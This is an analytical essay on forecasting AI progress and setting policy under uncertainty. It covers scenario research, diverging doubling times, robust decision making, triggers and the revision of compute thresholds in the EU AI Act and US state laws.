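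In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress runs at a constant 65% of the story's pace, it arrives after 35 months, in March 2028. At 70% to 90% of the pace, it arrives between May 2027 and January 2028. These dates assume the percentage stays constant, but the story's pace depends increasingly on AI that does research. A grade for 2025 covers a part of the story that depended little on such AI, so it is weak evidence about the later part, where progress becomes explosive.

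AI 2027 overestimated progress in 2025, while most panels had underestimated it in earlier years. AI 2027 might still have been a better guide than the panels, but nobody can tell from these grades, because they cover different questions and dates.

### Experiments with scenarios

Since most scenarios contain no forecast, some researchers have instead tested how scenarios affect the people who use them. Schnaars and Topol (1987) found that reading several scenarios did not improve the accuracy of people's sales forecasts.

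In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that scenarios can make forecasts worse. For example, he asked experts on Canada to consider how Quebec might leave the country or stay. After imagining detailed paths to each outcome, they rated many of the outcomes as more likely, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to far more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most, apparently because they found it easier to imagine each path.

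Suppose a planner gives three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then raises them to 60%, 45% and 35% after writing a story about each. Rescaling the new total of 140% to 100% gives 43%, 32% and 25%, so the least likely future has gained five points without new evidence. Planners can limit this effect by recording their probabilities before writing the stories and requiring a reason for every later change.

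Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied decisions rather than forecasts. Scenario planning improved the decisions of the management students they tested and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a possible gain or a possible loss.

These findings are compatible, because a person can learn to look at a decision from several sides without getting better at predicting sales. The study is evidence that scenario planning can improve judgement. It is weaker evidence that a ministry would decide better after a few workshops, because students working on an exercise have no departments or budgets to protect.

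### Why nobody can rank the methods

The methods cannot be ranked against each other because they produce different kinds of forecast. Extrapolation gives the value of a series at a date, a panel might estimate the chance that a model wins a medal, and the OECD's four classes describe paths that Hobbs and colleagues consider plausible. If AI progress stalls next year, an extrapolation will have failed. The OECD set will have included the stall, but that would not be a success in the same sense, because the set covers almost every outcome and would also have included an acceleration.

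Forecasts that seem to answer the same question often answer different ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that question wording can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of AGI stays the same. When two forecasting methods give estimates that far apart, the wording alone may therefore explain the difference.

They also list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The most important AI forecasts concern the 2030s and beyond, but the forecasts that have resolved are mostly about benchmarks a year or two ahead. Nagy and colleagues could draw on 62 technologies, whereas AI has only one history to study, and most of its measured progress comes from one family of models.

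AI outcomes are also closely correlated. When language models improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge all beat their forecasts together. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, together they are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 resolved questions carry about as much information as two. Adding more questions of the same kind can never bring the number above two.

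Sarma and colleagues consider the move towards earlier AGI dates a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. But these methods are not independent. Survey respondents read about the compute models, and modellers adjust their inputs when new benchmark results surprise them, so one shared mistake could move the dates in all three.

With so little independent evidence, luck can easily decide a comparison. Suppose a trend breaks in 20% of periods. One forecaster correctly gives a break a 20% chance each time, and another always gives it 50%. The first forecaster does better in the long run under the logarithmic score, which is higher when a forecaster gave more probability to what happened. But in a test of two independent periods, the first forecaster loses if at least one break occurs, which happens 36% of the time. The chance of losing falls to 12%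 over ten periods and about 9% over 20.

A panel that forecast AI progress poorly between 2021 and 2025 may have used a poor method, or a reasonable one in years of unusually fast progress. Its errors were consistently in the same direction, but they largely reflect one surprise about language models.

### A fair test

A fair test of forecasting methods would give every group of forecasters the same questions, information and deadline. One group would extrapolate trends, another would rely on expert judgement, a third would build scenarios and a fourth would combine scenarios with trend data. Assigning forecasters at random would make it unlikely that the most talented all end up in one group.

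The organisers would choose the data series in advance, drawing them at random from a long list without favouring trends that had lasted. The selection would include some series from outside AI and some measures that nobody has tuned models for. Each group would assign probabilities to a range of values one, two and three years ahead. The scenario group would have to divide the possible outcomes into classes that don't overlap and give each one a probability. Scenario writers may object that this misses the purpose of their work, so the test needs a second part.

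In that part, officials who had worked with one of the methods would choose between real policy options, such as how many AI testers to hire and whether to sign a long contract for computers. The organisers would later assess how much worse each choice turned out than the best option would have. This could show that a scenario exercise was useful even if it made nobody a better forecaster. Officials who hired too few testers because they trusted a trend line would do badly even if the line had been right until the last year.

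Running a new round of forecasts every six months would help more than adding questions to each round, because each new period brings some new surprises. Ten rounds would take about five years, plus the time for the last forecasts to resolve. Backtests could add more cases sooner if forecasters saw only the data published at the time, without later corrections. Backtests would suit extrapolation best, because a statistical program can be limited to data through 2020, while people would still know what happened later.

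The organisers would also have to report results separately for periods with and without a break. Extrapolation should easily do better while a trend lasts. Planners most need to know how much worse it does when the trend breaks, and whether the groups using scenarios notice the break sooner or make less damaging decisions in the meantime.

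## How far ahead governments can plan

A fair test of forecasting methods would take more than five years, and governments have to set budgets, staff numbers and legal thresholds before then. They can still work out the planning horizon for a particular policy decision, which is how far ahead a forecast is good enough to rely on. It depends on how much the credible growth rates differ and how large an error the policy can tolerate.

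### When two growth rates diverge

Suppose a government finds two doubling times credible, a and b months, where a is the shorter. After t months the faster path has doubled t/a times and the slower one t/b times, so the faster forecast is higher by a factor of 2^(t/a − t/b). The gap reaches a factor F after

t = log2(F) / (1/a − 1/b) months.

For AI time horizons, doubling times of about four months and seven months are both defensible. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 2 after about 9 months and by a factor of 4 after about 19. In general, forecasts with yearly growth factors g and h, where g is larger, differ by a factor of F after 12 × ln F / ln(g/h) months.

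| Quantity | Two credible rates | Months until forecasts differ 2-fold | Months until they differ 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubling every 4 or 7 months | 9 | 19 |
| Time horizon, METR's fits since 2024 and since 2019 | Doubling every 89 or 196 days | 5 | 11 |
| Training compute, if the trend holds | 5x or 4x a year | 37 | 75 |
| Training compute, if growth might slow | 4.5x or 2.5x a year | 14 | 28 |
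| Algorithmic efficiency | 6x or 2x a year | 8 | 15 |

Training compute looks predictable for three years only if forecasters rule out a slowdown. If they consider a slowdown credible, the planning horizon falls to 14 months, even though the past data are the same.

The right F depends on the decision. A testing body that could handle twice its expected workload by working overtime can accept a factor of 2. Planning for a growth rate halfway between the two also helps, because when the two paths differ by a factor of F, the plan differs from each by only √F. With doubling times of four and seven months, a midpoint plan stays within a factor of 2 of both paths for 19 months, compared with 9 months for a plan that follows one of them. Uncertainty about the starting point shortens the planning horizon. If the current level could be twice as high as measured, a policy that can absorb a factor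 of 4 has used half of that margin (on a log scale) on the first day.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Governments often want evidence that a trend has changed before they change a policy. In the invented series used earlier to illustrate break tests, a shift from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time took five to seven quarters to detect, and changing the law would take more time after that.

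The European Union's recent amendment of its AI Act shows how quickly legislation can change. The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, the Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. It entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. The EU moved quickly because the rules it wanted to postpone would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

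Adding eight months to the detection delay gives 23 to 29 months. By then, a forecast based on the old doubling time is behind the true path by a factor of 5.5 to 8.6. So a government that waits for statistical proof before legislating has no usable planning horizon for a policy that can tolerate only a fourfold error. It needs a policy that tolerates larger errors, a faster way to change the rules, or a reason to act before it has proof.

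### Short and long commitments

When a government makes a commitment, it needs a forecast that covers the time the commitment takes to have an effect, plus the time until someone can easily change it. For a number in a regulation, that may be less than a year. Commitments on chip supply, power and institutions need much longer forecasts, whatever the trend does, because waiting for a better forecast does not shorten the time it takes to build something like a power line.

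The power demand of frontier training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year. If that continues for five years, demand will rise 41-fold, but if the logarithmic growth rate halves, demand will rise only 6.4-fold. No forecast can settle which figure to build for, but a planner can secure land, permits and a grid connection for the larger case, build generating capacity for the smaller one, and add more later.

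National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amended AI Act postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties were postponed because member states had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the technical standards were not ready, not because AI progress had slowed. Naming the authorities and finishing the standards earlier would have been useful under any forecast.

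| Commitment | What to settle early | What to leave adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Who may change it, and when they review it | The number |
| Testing of AI models | A core of experienced staff and access to models | The number of models tested each year |
| Chips and power | Sites, permits and options to buy | The final size |
| Support for displaced workers | Legal basis and payment systems | The starting date and the amount |

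In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues similarly sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate models, and forums for international coordination are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on one timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if little time is left, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if there is plenty. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timelines openly, so that they know which policies to revisit when the evidence changes.

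They also base the timing of each policy on a particular kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what models have been shown to do, even if the models haven't been released, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue steadily, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait for measured effects on jobs and wages, but the systems that deliver it take years to set up.

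Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, many long preparations won't be finished in time. Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should start now and prioritize what they can finish quickly. That is sensible, but it can also leave too few resources for slow projects, which will matter most if these forecasts are wrong.

### Choosing a policy without one forecast

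In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a few candidate policies and test each against many possible futures, often thousands. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. This reverses the usual order of planning, in which analysts agree on a forecast and then find the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

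A common yardstick is regret, the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best available policy would have turned out in the same future. For example, a body might have to test every new model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The low, middle and high forecasts in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) imply that it would have roughly 30, 50 or 100 new models to test in 2028.

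Suppose the capacity to test one model costs 1 unit and each untested model does 3 units of harm. The body can hire enough staff to test 30, 50 or 100 models. Or it can hire enough to test 50 and pay outside testers a retainer of 10 units, which lets it buy up to 50 more tests at 1.5 units each.

| Policy | Regret if 30 models | Regret if 50 models | Regret if 100 models | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
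| Staff for 30 | 0 | 40 | 140 | 140 |
| Staff for 50 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staff for 100 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Staff for 50 plus retainer | 30 | 10 | 35 | 35 |

The retainer has by far the smallest worst case, although it is not the best policy in any of the three futures. Its worst case remains the smallest as long as the retainer costs less than 45 units.

The method still needs probabilities. Staffing for 50 without a retainer has a lower average cost if the chance of 100 models is below about 13%. But officials only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below 13%, which is much easier than agreeing on a full forecast. The analysis also depends on which futures officials think to include. In a future with 300 models, for example, 200 would go untested even with the retainer.

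Adaptive pathways are a method for planning the order of decisions. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) described it in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, using water management in the Rhine delta as their case. For each measure, planners identify a tipping point, the condition under which the measure stops working well enough. A dyke, for example, protects the land up to a certain water level, regardless of the year the water reaches it. The planners then map which measures could follow, and check that early choices don't rule out later ones.

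The testing body's first measure, testing every model in-house, works up to a tipping point of about 50 models a year. After that, it could buy outside tests, make developers pay for audits, or test only the models closest to the frontier. Each option needs preparation, such as a contract or a legal power. If the law that created the body required it to do all testing with its own staff, the first two options would be ruled out from the start.

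### Setting a trigger early enough

A trigger is an observable event or measured value, fixed in advance, that starts a review or an action. It has to come before the tipping point by as much time as the next measure takes to prepare. If the preparation takes L months and the quantity doubles every d months, the trigger belongs at

tipping point / 2^(L/d).

For example, a government might want a new law in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. If the law takes eight months to bring into force and time horizons double every seven months, the government can start work when they reach 76 hours, but it has to start at 42 hours if they double every four months. Starting at 42 hours is safer because nobody can be sure which rate applies.

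Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines when AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger may come too late for a law. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, AI would go from two-week projects (about 80 working hours) to month-long ones in a little over four months. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so 42 or 80 hours can't serve as a trigger until someone builds longer tasks.

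Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests meant to last for years, and none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to specify in advance which capability will matter, and the right response depends on the circumstances.

However, a trigger that doesn't require anyone to do anything is easy to ignore. A reasonable middle course is for the trigger to start a review automatically but leave the outcome open. For instance, an agency could have to publish its decision and reasons within 60 days of a trigger. Measures that take long to prepare but are easy to cancel, such as drafting emergency rules, could start automatically.

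Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and humans reviewed it. The models' role matters less here than it would if the report presented new data, because its recommendations are arguments that readers can assess directly.

### Anthropic's factor of 2

Anthropic measures AI's effect on its own research against a doubling of the pace of progress. If the pace of growth might double, the formula for when forecasts with and without the speedup differ by a factor of F reduces to b × log2(F), where b is the old doubling time. The forecasts therefore differ by a factor of 2 after one old doubling time, or seven months from now if b is seven months.

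A ratio also measures acceleration that happens before AI can do research alone. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that this acceleration could be substantial. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

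It is hard to decide when a company has crossed a threshold of 2. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a rule requires action only once the whole interval is above 2, the company doesn't have to act yet, while if it requires action unless the whole interval is below 2, the company should already have acted. The choice between these rules matters more here than a slightly better estimate would.

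For a dangerous and fast-moving capability, the second rule is better because the first can take many months to trigger. The second will raise more false alarms, so the initial response should be reversible, such as closer outside monitoring. The baseline needs to be fixed in advance, because a company that can choose its own comparison period can change the ratio considerably. Someone other than the company should do the measuring.

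### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws implicitly rely on a trend. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The threshold is the same in the text as amended in July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

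EU negotiators reached their final agreement in December 2023, and the rules for these models became enforceable in August 2026. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it rose about 55-fold between those dates. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public compute estimate, used 50 times the threshold.

Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI, assign 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes the way it was divided from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns are running totals, and the last column counts only models released that year.

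| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, while one that moves with the largest training run covers about 15 each year. Kumar and Manning checked their method on 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within its interval, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which makes the check weaker evidence. They also estimated that 23 models would be above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24. This is stronger evidence, although they had given the method the size of that year's largest model.

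The EU may have to supervise fewer models, because some are never offered in Europe, or more, because the rules may also cover modified versions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, includes a separate projection for dates up to August 2026, with intervals that run from 25 models to 2,007. An agency that based its hiring on one median would be taking a considerable risk.

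A compute threshold meant to keep catching only the leading models has to rise with compute, by a factor of about 20 in two years, whereas one meant to keep catching every model with a fixed dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve, by a factor of 9 in two years if efficiency grows 3x a year. After two years the two thresholds would differ about 180-fold, so no single threshold can serve both purposes. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the top 10 to 20 models and dealing with the spread of older capabilities by other means.

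They also name two developments that would undermine the threshold. Developers could improve models through post-training that needs little extra compute, or efficiency could grow faster than compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of the first, but GPT-5 then improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects more broadly that a threshold based on one dimension departs from the original Act's technology-neutral approach.

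The Commission can respond without a new law, because Article 51 directs it to amend the threshold through delegated acts, which it adopts itself, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and the Council then have time to object, and either can extend that time by three months, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

This faster procedure has not sped up the decision. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An internal Commission note listed a review among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's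 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A power to amend shortens the legal procedure but may not reduce the time officials take to decide whether to use it.

California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, which on the median forecast will cover 81 models by the end of 2028. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

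Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must have independent annual audits from 1 January 2028, which neither of the other states requires. Between the signing and the first audits, time horizons would grow about 22-fold if they double every four months (4.5 doublings), or about 6-fold if they double every seven. The delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and auditors also need time to learn the work.

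A long delay does less damage to an audit requirement than it would to a rule about particular capabilities, because checking whether a developer complies with the law still makes sense if models improve faster than expected. Only the compute threshold in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* depends on a trend. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins with death or serious injury to more than 50 people, a measure that does not go out of date as computers improve.

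### How often to review

A review only has to measure the current level and reset the rule to match, without the long wait for a break test to show that growth has changed. The largest error then depends on the time between reviews plus the time needed to put a change into force. The table assumes that a rule follows a seven-month doubling time when the true one is four months, and that each review measures the level correctly.

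| Time between reviews | Largest error if a change takes 8 months | Largest error if a change takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1 year | 4.4-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 years | 26-fold | 20-fold |

An annual review is tolerable if a rule can still work after a roughly fourfold change, but otherwise it is much too slow. Erben and colleagues calculate that compute thresholds reviewed every six months have to allow for compute doubling between reviews.

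The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, no longer follows a purely annual schedule. It first appeared in January 2025, and an extra Key Update followed in October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain the change in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between the two publications, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%. The improvements came largely without bigger training runs, so a government watching only compute would have seen little reason for an early review.

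It makes sense to publish evidence every few months but to open a legal review only once or twice a year, or sooner if a trigger is met. An error in a report can be corrected in the next one, while a mistaken legal change may already have cost companies money. Illinois does something similar inside companies. Developers must give monthly updates to employees who report a safety concern and quarterly summaries to directors, but audits are annual.

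### The case against frequent revision

Companies need to know which rules will apply to a model before they pay to train it. The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act's flexible idea of systemic risk builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. A threshold that moves every few months would add to that uncertainty. Training runs typically take two to six months, so a developer could start a run below the threshold and finish above it.

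Late changes also reward companies that wait. The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before many of them were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had already paid to comply, and the next deadline will be less believable.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A regulator that lowered a threshold because of a noisy measurement and raised it again two quarters later would lose time and authority.

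Every review also gives lobbyists another opportunity to argue for a weaker rule. If the threshold is tied to the largest known training run, developers can manipulate it by choosing what to disclose. For example, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Grok 4. A developer that disclosed a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26 and exempt all the models in between. By keeping the run secret, it could keep the threshold low, so that more of its smaller rivals' models stayed subject to the rules.

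These are good reasons to limit how often rules change, but they don't justify leaving a threshold unchanged for years. An outdated threshold also creates uncertainty, because people expect it to change but don't know when. Minimum periods between changes would reduce the effect of false alarms, and the old rule could still apply to models already in training. Erben and colleagues prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would know the subject better than a committee that meets once a year. They concede that this makes the timing of changes less predictable, and suggest that regulators publish the range they expect for future thresholds.

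Lobbying is harder to address because a fixed rule does not prevent it. France and Germany lobbied for a higher threshold while the Commission was deciding whether to change it. Publishing the method for setting the threshold would at least force companies to argue about the evidence, and independent checks of reported compute would make strategic disclosure riskier.

Legislators could also write a schedule into the rule, for example a threshold that starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises fourfold a year. Developers would then know years ahead what the threshold will be. But the schedule itself relies on extrapolating compute growth. If that growth slowed to 2.1-fold a year, the threshold would overtake the largest run after about three and a half years and cover no new models. With a fixed review every two years, the regulator would find at the first review that the threshold was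 about a third of the largest run instead of a tenth, and could still correct it in time.
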